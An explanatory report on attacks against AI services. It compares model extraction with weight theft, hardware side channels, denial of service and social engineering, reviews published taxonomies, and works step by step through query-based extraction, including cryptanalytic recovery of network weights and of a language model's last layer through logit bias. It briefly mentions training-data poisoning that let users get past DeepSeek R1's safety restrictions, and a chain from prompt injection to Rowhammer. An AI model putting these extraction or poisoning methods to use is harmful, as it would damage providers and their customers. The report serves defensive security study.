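# How model extraction differs from social engineering, hardware attacks and denial of service on AI systems

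## The parts of an AI service that can be attacked

An AI service is a machine-learning model that an organisation, the provider, runs on its own or rented computers and lets customers use over the internet. The best known offer large language models, which take in text and produce text. Attackers can collect the model's answers and train a copy on them (model extraction), copy the stored files that hold the model, spy on or disturb the chips that run it (hardware attacks), overload the service with work (denial of service), or deceive the people who look after it (social engineering). A provider with good defences against one of these attacks may have none against another, because each works through a different part of the service.

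Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide the parts of an AI service that an attacker can reach into the learned model, its data, the software infrastructure, the environment in which the model runs, and the hardware. They add that ordinary break-ins are often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that are common in the academic literature, provided the attacker can get into the network. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, find 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems, most of them unlike the flaws of ordinary software. A coarser division is enough for comparing the main kinds of attack, and can be made by following a single request through the service.

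### From the customer's program to the serving software

Suppose a company's program needs a summary of a contract. It sends the text to the provider's API (application programming interface), which takes requests from customers' programs and returns the model's answers. The request also includes the model's name, settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer's account. Anyone who has the key can use the service at the customer's expense.

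The request then has to pass several checks, which the API error codes published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrate. Cloudflare, a company whose network stands in front of Anthropic's servers, rejects any request to the main Claude interface that exceeds 32 megabytes. Other codes indicate an invalid key (401), a billing problem (402), a key without the necessary permission (403) or a customer who has hit a rate limit (429). Code 529 means that the API is temporarily overloaded, and a customer can receive it without having done anything unusual. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains that the company limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each customer organisation as a whole, not for each key.

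A language model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, handles a request. The server converts the text into tokens and sends the request to the copy of the model with the lightest load, where it joins a queue. In measuring load, the server counts each waiting request four times as much as a running one. *Simple is Better* (2026) describes how a large provider has many clusters of such copies, each with its own scheduler. The copies keep some intermediate results in memory after a request has finished, so a later request that opens with the same text can skip part of the work and usually gets its first token sooner.

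### From tokens to an answer

A model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has, how wide they are, and what each one does with the previous layer's output. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training sets. When a copy of the model starts up, the software builds the architecture and then loads the weights into it.

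The calculation runs on accelerators, chips that perform many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common are graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and its models are too large for a single chip and are split across tens of chips or more. The weights of a model in service are therefore in at least two kinds of place: the files in storage and the memory of every group of chips that runs a copy.

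An answer comes about in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel. In the second, decoding, they produce the output one token at a time. At each step the last layer turns an internal list of numbers *h* (the hidden state) into one score for every token in the vocabulary, typically by multiplying it by a matrix of weights: *z* = *Wh*. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

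pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at 0.5. A lower temperature therefore makes the most likely token even more likely. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities on request, and at T = 1 these equal the logits up to one shared constant. They reveal far more about the logits than the chosen token alone does.

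The software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, usually after dropping the least likely candidates. Anthropic keeps the most likely ones, which together make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. The software adds the new token to the text and repeats the cycle until the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches its maximum length. The server then converts the tokens back into text and returns it with a count of the tokens used and, where the API offers them, the log-probabilities.

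Decoding is hard to run efficiently because, in a standard model, the chips must read all the weights from memory at every step. Gordic points out that for a request running alone, this entire reading yields one token. Providers therefore process many requests in a batch, so that each reading serves all of them. But according to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), one long prompt in a batch slows every other request in the same step. If the memory that holds intermediate results fills up, the software suspends some requests and has to reload or recompute their results later. One customer's demand can therefore slow down other customers' requests without a break-in.

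Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers hide it. In a sample response in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot see. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer receives either a summary written by a different model or no readable reasoning. The full reasoning still goes to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the reasoning is encrypted because it is especially useful to anyone who wants to train a rival model on Claude's output. On several of Anthropic's newest models, the API now also discards encrypted reasoning that arrives from an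 account with no link to the one that created it.

### A fictional provider

Real providers publish few figures about their systems, so the calculations here use an invented provider, Larchfield. It has one model, whose weights fill 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes). It also has one million customer accounts and enough accelerators to produce one million output tokens a second.

At two bytes per weight, a common format, the terabyte holds 500 billion weights. Storing one copy would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice because the intermediate results also need room. If Larchfield's chips had to read all the weights separately for every token, they would have to read a million terabytes a second. Processing requests in batches of 1,000 reduces that to 1,000 terabytes a second.

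At full capacity, Larchfield generates 86.4 billion tokens a day, or one token a second for each account. If each answer is 1,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, that is 1,000 answers a second, or about 86 a day per account. An English token is roughly four bytes of text, so Larchfield's total output is about 4 megabytes a second. At that rate, the service takes almost three days to output as many bytes as its weights contain.

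### What an attacker could want, and where it is

Some of what Larchfield owns is in one place and some of it is not in any particular place.

| What has value | Where it is | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files in storage; memory of the chips that run the model | The model itself, to run without paying or to alter |
| Behaviour | In no file; each answer shows a little of it | Material for training a copy |
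| Protected reasoning | On the provider's servers; with customers in encrypted form | Better training material than answers alone |
| Computing capacity | Accelerators in data centres | Free use, or an interrupted service |
| Credentials | API keys in customers' programs; staff passwords and access keys on laptops and servers | Entry to whatever the credential opens |
| Staff knowledge | People, documents, messages, source code | Methods for building a comparable model |

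Behaviour differs from the other parts because the provider sells it. Larchfield can restrict access to the weights, but it still has to let every paying customer see what the model does. Capacity is also unusual, because an attacker can use it up but nobody can copy it.

Staff knowledge is probably the hardest part to put a boundary around. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, covers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. RAND therefore considers them harder to protect than weights, but it does not think the problem is intractable, and leading developers may already have many of the basic measures in place.

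### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers describe harm to a system in terms of three properties. One is confidentiality, which means that information reaches only those its owner has authorised. An intruder who copies Larchfield's weights breaches confidentiality, even if the service keeps running as before. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that research on attacks against machine learning tends to class such breaches under "privacy". A "privacy attack" in that literature may therefore not involve personal data.

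Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends and that nobody has tampered with it. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions.

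Availability means that customers get timely and reliable access. Larchfield loses availability if someone floods it with requests for very long answers until other customers get overload errors, even if no secrets leak and the answers that do arrive are correct.

IAPS argues that integrity gets too little attention, since market forces already push providers to keep their services running and there is at least some work on keeping weights secret. An accident in the software that runs Anthropic's models lends this some support. According to Anthropic, a faulty configuration on its TPU servers began on 25 August 2025 to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, and a few people who had asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. The company took until 2 September to identify the fault and reverse the change, whereas customers would have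 noticed an outage within minutes.

### What a threat model states

A service can be judged secure only against a particular kind of attacker, which a threat model defines by goal, access and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send queries from those who control some of the training data, the documents that a model reads while it works, or the model itself. Attackers who can only send queries learn more from an API that returns log-probabilities than from one that returns only text. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the interface shows, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to test defences against the worst case.

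Larchfield has to prepare for two kinds of attacker who might want its model. The first has a hundred ordinary accounts, sees only text and knows nothing about the architecture. The second has an engineer's password and a plan of the internal network. A stricter rate limit on the API would slow the first but not the second. Published taxonomies tend to cover only one of them. Vassilev and colleagues include only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, while Smith and Ingram concentrate on break-ins.

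## Sorting attacks by route and by goal

The usual names for attacks on AI services describe different aspects of an attack. "Model extraction" describes the attacker's goal, which is to copy the model. "Social engineering" and "hardware attack" describe the attacker's route, through people or chips, but not the goal. "Denial of service" describes an effect, which is that customers cannot use the service. One incident can therefore have several of these names. If someone measures the power drawn by one of Larchfield's chips and works out part of the model from the readings, that is both a hardware attack and model extraction.

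Separating an attack's route from its goal removes most of the confusion. The route is what the attack works through: the model's answers, stored files and servers, hardware, serving capacity, or people. The goal is what the attacker wants: a copy of the model, altered behaviour, an interrupted service, or free use of it. Published taxonomies mix the two in different ways and differ on what counts as extraction.

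### Four published taxonomies

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or scores its input, from attacks on generative AI, which produces new text or images. They then sort each group by the attacker's goal. Their index for predictive AI lists model extraction as one of four privacy attacks. Their index for generative AI does not list it, though the best-known services now run on generative models.

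The taxonomy defines extraction as learning about a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries, but in two of its examples the information came from the hardware and not from the model's answers. One research team recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic radiation of the hardware. Another used Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. Yet the taxonomy does not list access to a chip among its six attacker capabilities.

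*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, objects that this way of sorting lists the same attack repeatedly. For example, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has three identification numbers in NIST's taxonomy. The guide instead sorts eleven attacks by technical method and lists eleven impacts separately. It defines extraction as systematically querying a model without being able to see inside it. Rowhammer is a separate category because the attacker targets memory. Both lead to an impact called "model leakage", so the guide comes close to sorting attacks by route and goal.

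Its coverage is narrow, however. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that ordinary security measures are in place, and they leave out model theft through unauthorised access unless it interferes with training or running the model. None of their eleven attacks works by deceiving people. Rowhammer is the only one aimed at hardware, which leaves no obvious place for an attacker who only observes a chip. They also distinguish extraction from distillation (training one model on another's outputs) by intent and legitimacy. This distinction rests on neither route nor goal, since the same queries and training can count as extraction or distillation depending on whether the provider permits them.

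*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides an attack into stages, from reconnaissance to impact. In the technique it calls "Extract AI Model", an attacker queries an API repeatedly and trains a separate model on the answers. Copying files after a break-in is a different technique, "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". Either can end in the same loss, "AI Intellectual Property Theft", after which the thief can use the model without paying.

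ATLAS also covers attacks on people, mainly under phishing, which includes calls with cloned voices. It covers hardware less well. Its "Physical Environment Access" entry concerns tampering with the data a system collects from its surroundings, for example through a camera, rather than with the hardware itself. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their list with an earlier version of ATLAS, they found nothing that matched Rowhammer. ATLAS has two main techniques for overload. "Denial of AI Service" is meant to degrade or shut down a service, and "Cost Harvesting" is meant to make it expensive for its owner. MITRE rates extraction, exfiltration and phishing as "realized", denial of service as "demonstrated" and cost harvesting only as "feasible".

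*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) puts copying and overload under one heading. It is an entry in a top-ten list of risks to applications built on language models, published by OWASP, an international organisation known for a similar list about web software. The entry covers floods of requests, attacks that run up ruinous bills, extraction through an API and the training of a rival model on the outputs. OWASP groups them because they all exploit applications that let users run the model without adequate limits. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped an earlier category called model theft.

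This is only partly convincing. A rate limit hinders both flooding and copying, but many of the countermeasures in the same entry help against only one of them. For example, hiding log-probabilities does not relieve an overloaded server, and switching to a reduced service under heavy load does not prevent copying. A copier who spreads modest requests over many months may never consume an unusual amount. The entry also includes "side-channel attacks", which OWASP uses to mean abuse of the model's input filters, whereas hardware researchers use the term for leaks through timing, power or radiation.

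The 2026 edition focuses even more on cost. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists ten categories, none of which is called model theft. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security company, reports that unbounded consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth and now centres on attackers who trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Someone who copies a model by paying full price for every answer hardly fits that description. However, OWASP (2026) maps the new list to NIST's frameworks and to ATLAS, which makes it easier to match its categories with theirs.

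The AI Exchange, another OWASP project, sorts attacks almost entirely by route. Its *2. Input threats* lists three ways to steal or copy a model: a leak during development, a leak from the running system, and "model exfiltration". *4. Runtime conventional security threats* explains that the last term means copying a model through normal use, as opposed to breaking into a live system to reach its memory or stored parameters. This can confuse readers who move between documents, because elsewhere in computer security "exfiltration" usually means carrying data out of a network.

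| Taxonomy | Main basis for sorting | Model extraction | Copying the stored file | People | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | Type of AI, then goal | A privacy attack, predictive AI only | Out of scope | No category | Side channels and Rowhammer, as means of extraction |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Technical method | A category, by queries only | Out of scope | No category | Rowhammer only |
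| MITRE, in ATLAS | Stage, then technique | A technique, by queries only | A separate technique | Phishing | No match for Rowhammer in the version compared |
| OWASP, 2025 list | Weakness | Part of unbounded consumption | No heading | No heading | No heading |

### The categories defined

Each common category becomes clearer if its definition states both a route and a goal, or says which of the two it leaves open.

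| Category | Route | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | What the running model gives off: its answers, or signals from its hardware | A copy of the behaviour, weights or architecture |
| Weight theft | Stored files and servers, sometimes by way of people | The weights themselves |
| Hardware attack | Chips and memory | Open: a copy, altered behaviour or an interrupted service |
| Denial of service | Serving capacity | Usually an interrupted service or ruinous costs |
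| Social engineering | People | Open |

Extraction and weight theft have nearly the same goal, but an extractor has to reconstruct the model and usually ends up with an approximation, called a surrogate, while a thief gets the actual weights. An intruder who breaks into a server and reads the weights from the chips' memory is also a thief. DeepSteal, an attack that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, is harder to classify. Researchers used Rowhammer bit flips to recover some of a model's weights remotely. They obtained real weights, but they inferred them from the memory's behaviour instead of copying a file, so under these definitions the attack is extraction through hardware.

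The row for denial of service includes the word "usually" because the definition is based on the effect, and someone can use up a service's capacity without wanting to interrupt it. MITRE and Vassilev et al. both include intention in their definitions. This is reasonable for describing attackers but awkward for a provider, who sees the overload long before learning what anyone intended.

The table has no separate category for attackers who want to use a model for free. Someone who finds an API key in published code and uses the model at the key owner's expense is not trying to copy the model or slow it down. MITRE distinguishes this kind of resource hijacking from cost harvesting, in which the attacker's goal is to run up the victim's bill.

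### The perfect-safeguard test

An analyst can find the route of an attack by asking, for each safeguard, whether the attack would have failed if that safeguard had been perfect and everything else had stayed the same. If so, the attack went through the part of the service that the safeguard protects. Lawyers use a similar test when they ask whether damage would have occurred "but for" someone's act.

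| Route | The safeguard, if it were perfect |
|---|---|
| Answers | Customers can use the answers, but nobody can build a copy from them |
| Stored files and servers | Nobody can read, change or send a file except as the provider's rules allow |
| Hardware | The computation leaks nothing besides its output, and no outsider can disturb it |
| Serving capacity | No customer's demand can slow down another's requests or cost the provider more than it brings in |
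| People | Nobody on the staff acts on a false identity or a false story |

No provider has safeguards like these, but the test only requires imagining them. The safeguard for answers may be impossible, since answers that are useful to customers are generally also useful for training.

The test has to hold the attacker's conduct fixed. Otherwise no safeguard would ever count as decisive, because a thief who found the files locked might have tried to deceive an engineer instead. An incident that does more than one kind of harm needs a separate test for each.

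### Four cases

Suppose first that a paying customer of Larchfield trains a copy on the model's answers. The customer has a valid account, keeps within the rate limits and sees only text. The safeguard on the answers would have stopped the copying, while better protection for the files, chips, capacity or staff would not have, so this is model extraction in the ordinary sense. Stricter checks on new customers might also have stopped it, but they also control who receives answers, so the route is the same. All four taxonomies cover the case, though NIST's does so only if one puts a language model under its heading for predictive AI.

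Now suppose an employee receives a message from someone posing as a colleague and sends that person the weights. A perfect safeguard on people would have stopped this. A perfect safeguard on files might not have, depending on Larchfield's rules. If the rules allowed the employee to send the weights to colleagues outside the building, enforcing them perfectly would not have stopped the transfer, so people are the only route. If the rules required a second person's approval, enforcing them would have stopped it, so the attack had two routes. Either way, this is weight theft by social engineering, not extraction, because the attacker has not reconstructed anything. MITRE would record it as phishing followed by exfiltration, while the NIST and Japanese taxonomies leave it out.

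Larchfield rents some of its computers from a cloud company, and another customer runs a program on one of the same machines. The program repeatedly times its own work, which slows down whenever the model makes heavy use of the parts they share. The customer uses the pattern of delays to infer how many layers the model has and roughly how large they are. The route is hardware, since the customer did this without querying the model, opening a file or speaking to anyone, and perfect isolation of the hardware would have stopped the attack. The goal is to copy one part of the model, its architecture.

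This is therefore both a hardware attack and model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues would count it as extraction, judging by their examples, although it does not fit their definition. Kiribuchi and colleagues have no exact category for it, since the tenant neither queries the model nor flips bits. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, classifies access more precisely, as remote or privileged access to software, or digital or physical access to hardware. The tenant has digital access to hardware, which *SoK* describes as common in public clouds.

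The last case is a copying campaign so heavy that it slows the service. Suppose Larchfield can produce a million output tokens a second, and ordinary customers use 900,000 of them. Then 5,000 accounts begin collecting training material, each requesting a 1,000-token answer every 25 seconds. Together they request 200,000 tokens a second, which raises total demand to 1.1 million. If Larchfield turns nobody away, its backlog grows by 100,000 tokens a second. After ten minutes, the backlog reaches 60 million tokens, equal to a minute of the service's full output.

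The campaign caused two harms, the copy of the model and the delay to other customers. Perfect sharing of capacity would have protected those customers by limiting the campaign to the spare 100,000 tokens a second, but the copying would have continued at half the speed. A perfect safeguard on the answers would have prevented the copy, but if the attacker had kept sending the same requests, the queue would still have grown. The attacker therefore made the copy through the answers and delayed other customers by using capacity, although the copy was the only goal.

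Larchfield's engineers will probably notice the delay first. If they treat the incident only as an overload and add 20 per cent more capacity, the queue will disappear and the attackers will get all the tokens they request, about 17 billion a day.

### Attacks that need several steps

Many attacks need more than one step, so one could fairly object that no single label is right for them. Banerjee and colleagues describe an attack in which instructions placed in a model's input (prompt injection) trigger a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated access to memory next to the model's weights, which flips some of the weights' bits (Rowhammer), and the model starts to misidentify objects. The attack would fail if the model ignored the instructions, the library lacked the bug, or the memory resisted bit flips.

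The objection rules out single labels, but the test still works because it can return several routes for one attack. The goal in this example is still altered behaviour, and the routes include both software and hardware. Calling the whole attack a "hardware attack" would mislead, because it suggests an attacker close to the machine. The attacker in Banerjee and colleagues' example starts with only a prompt, and they stress that combining attacks lets someone with little access achieve what would otherwise require much more.

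A defender benefits when an attack chains several routes together. Suppose an attack needs three steps, which succeed independently with chances of 50, 40 and 50 per cent. The whole attack then succeeds one time in ten. Halving the chance of any one step halves the overall chance, so Larchfield can work on whichever step is cheapest to defend against.

The test is harder to apply to attacks with alternative routes. Suppose a group breaks into Larchfield's storage on the same night as it deceives an engineer, and each attempt yields a full set of weights. Neither perfect storage nor a perfectly careful engineer would have prevented the loss alone, so testing the safeguards one at a time seems to show that the attack had no route. The remedy is to look for the smallest combination of perfect safeguards that would have stopped the attack, which here is perfect storage together with a perfectly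 careful engineer.

If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance, the group would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Perfectly secure storage would cut that only to 50 per cent, whereas one perfect safeguard in a chain cuts it to zero.

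## Model extraction through queries

A model calculates its outputs from its weights, so each output narrows down what the weights can be. An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs has a set of equations in which the weights are the unknowns. For the simplest models, the attacker can solve these equations with a calculator. For small neural networks, researchers use methods borrowed from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. For large language models, no published method recovers weights beyond the last layer, so people who want a copy train a new model on the outputs instead.

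### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three aims an attacker may have when copying a model. Accuracy means that the copy does the original's task well. Fidelity means that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Functional equivalence is stricter and means that the two agree on every possible input.

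Suppose a spam filter labels 90 of 100 emails correctly. A surrogate that labels 95 correctly is more accurate, but it agrees with the original on at most 95 emails and possibly on as few as 85. A surrogate with perfect fidelity gets the same 90 right and repeats all ten mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a rival who wants a product to sell, but a spammer who tests messages on a copy needs fidelity, because messages that get past the copy also have to get past the original.

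An attacker who sees only a model's answers can at most achieve functional equivalence, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the original. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant and passes on the result. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the answers. In many networks, the same is true of doubling a neuron's input weights and constant while halving its output weights. The attacker can therefore find weights that behave like the original ones, but cannot know whether they match those in the provider's files.

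Even extracting a functionally equivalent model can take an infeasible number of queries in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that return zero on almost all inputs, so an attacker learns nothing until a query happens to hit the exception. If the exception depends on ten input features with 256 possible values each, the search can take about 10²⁴ queries. They designed these networks for the proof, so the result does not rule out efficient attacks on ordinary networks.

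Training a surrogate on the original's answers works for almost any kind of model and is the usual way to get accuracy, but it is less good at fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and knew the training settings, yet the best surrogate agreed with the original only 93.4 per cent of the time. One reason is that training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. An attacker who wants functional equivalence has to calculate the weights rather than train a surrogate.

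### A model with three unknowns

The calculation is easiest to follow for logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no questions. With two inputs, the model has two weights and a constant called the bias, and it returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds, which are a simple sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. The attacker sends three queries.

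| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the log-odds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b |

The first answer gives the bias. Subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and no longer has to pay for queries. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals, as in the table, shifts the results by less than 0.005.

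A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so copying it takes *d* + 1 queries, regardless of how much data the owner collected to train it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on a range of data sets and needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. On Google's prediction service of the time, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. They also attacked two live services, Amazon's and BigML's, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the surrogate matched the original on every input they tried.

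The equations for a neural network are harder to solve because they are no longer linear in the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues solved them approximately by adjusting a surrogate's weights until its probabilities fitted the ones they had collected. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, they used 11,125 queries to train a surrogate that gave the same label as the original on 99.96 per cent of the test data.

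### When the model returns only a label

The obvious countermeasure is to withhold the probabilities. In the example, the attacker would then see only "yes" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero and "no" otherwise. The attacker can still work out the ratios between the weights and the bias from these labels, but not their overall scale, because weights of 20 and −10 with a bias of 5 would give the same labels.

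The label is "yes" at (0, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0), so it changes somewhere in between. Each test at the midpoint halves the interval, so ten tests locate the change at x₁ = −0.25, to within a thousandth. At that point −0.25w₁ + b = 0, so w₁ is four times the bias. A similar search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) finds a change at x₂ = 0.5, so w₂ is −2 times the bias. The bias is positive because the label at (0, 0) is "yes". After 23 queries instead of three, the attacker can reproduce almost every label, though not the probabilities.

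In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, a search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as solving the equations. Training a surrogate and then querying the inputs on which it was least certain produced 99 per cent agreement with the target model after 827 queries. For neural networks, they needed 108,200 queries per model for a similar result, and they were unsure whether an attacker would save money compared with paying for the service. Hiding the probabilities therefore increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent extraction.

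Extraction from labels alone takes more queries because each label contains so little information. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha et al., 2026) points out that a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 for ten classes. The paper distinguishes five kinds of output: the label alone, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few classes, all the probabilities, and the raw logits. Research on deeper networks started with the logits and only later moved to the label alone.

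### Finding the kinks in a deeper network

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The output of such a network follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where the slope changes. For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) returns zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit of x. The neuron's sum is zero at the kink, so its constant must be −2 times its input weight. The change in slope shows that the input weight times the output weight is 6. Input and output weights of 2 and 3 give the same answer to every query as weights of 1 and 6.

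If the neuron calculated max(0, 4 − 2x) instead, it would be on to the left of the kink and off to the right. The slope would go from −6 to 0, which is also a rise of 6. In a larger network, other neurons add to the slope on both sides, so an attacker who sees a rise of 6 cannot tell which of the two neurons caused it. Cryptanalysts call this unknown the neuron's sign, and finding it has been one of the main obstacles in this research.

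*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that uses these kinks, the points where the slope of a network's output changes, to extract the whole network. The attacker moves along a line through the input space until the slope changes, then measures how much it changes in each input direction, which gives the weights of one neuron up to a common factor. After doing the same for every neuron in the first layer and working out the signs, the attacker can calculate what that layer does and start on the second. The largest network extracted in the paper recognised handwritten digits and had 100,480 parameters (weights and constants). Extracting it took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs were never off by more than 0.00000003.

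The attack relies on favorable conditions, in which the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the complete output with 64-bit precision. For deeper networks, the time needed to try out the signs could also double with every additional neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this obstacle with faster ways of finding the signs. But *Navigating the Deep* (2025) showed that the other half of the method, which finds the weights up to their sign, had failed beyond the third hidden layer. It improved both halves, and its attack recovered deeper networks from start to finish, with rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic becoming the main limit.

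### Deep networks that return only labels

An attacker who sees only labels cannot see the kinks, because the answer is "dog" on both sides of them. The attacker can still find the boundary between inputs labelled "dog" and those labelled "car". This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) follow the boundary to these bends and use them in place of the kinks. They report recovering 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 neurons that sorts small photographs into ten classes. An attack published a few weeks earlier, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), had recovered four neurons.

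Later work makes the result look less complete. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the 2024 experiments on trained networks found the signs by reading the networks' internal values, which a real attacker could not do. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), they found that some neurons are on for practically every input, so they hardly ever produce a bend, yet their weights still affect all later layers. The number of queries needed to catch such a neuron switching grows exponentially with depth. They instead infer the missing weights from bends that the next layer causes.

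In 2026 Ito and colleagues ran the whole attack on trained networks using only labels, which they believe no one had done before. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the surrogates agreed with them on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random numbers rather than pictures, so the figure does not directly measure how well the surrogates would do at the original task.

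High agreement between a surrogate and the original model is also weak evidence that an attacker has found the right weights. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack privileged access to a network's internal values, then removed part of that access. The attack recovered the signs less accurately, but the surrogates of the smallest networks still agreed with the originals on 98.9 to 99.9 per cent of the inputs. On two larger image classifiers, agreement was only 56 and 58 per cent, even with the privileged access.

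### The last layer of a language model

The easiest part of a language model to extract through queries is the matrix *W*, which turns the hidden state *h* into logits. The hidden state may contain only a few thousand numbers, a count called the hidden dimension, while there may be 100,000 logits. Because the logits are all computed from the hidden state, they cannot vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows the effect. Suppose its logits are

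z = (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂, 2h₁ − h₂)

One prompt produces the hidden state (1, 0) and the logits (1, 0, 1, 2). Another produces (0, 1) and the logits (0, 1, 1, −1). A third produces (3, 2) and the logits (3, 2, 5, 4), which are three times the first list plus twice the second. The logits for any other prompt will also be a mixture of the first two lists. An attacker who sees only the logits can collect lists until every new one is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the hidden dimension.

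The *n* answers form a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, cannot exceed the hidden dimension. Real logits contain rounding errors, so researchers look for a sudden drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much each additional direction contributes. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six open models and recovered the hidden dimension to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 and traced the difference to the model itself, which uses only 757 dimensions.

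An attacker can also recover the matrix *W* from the same data, but only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible square matrix G, replacing *W* with *W*G and *h* with G⁻¹*h* leaves all the logits unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell from them which version the provider uses.

No commercial API returned the full list of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's logit, for instance to discourage an unwanted word. A customer could use the bias to lift chosen tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities and correct for the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full list of logits, up to a shared constant.

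With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
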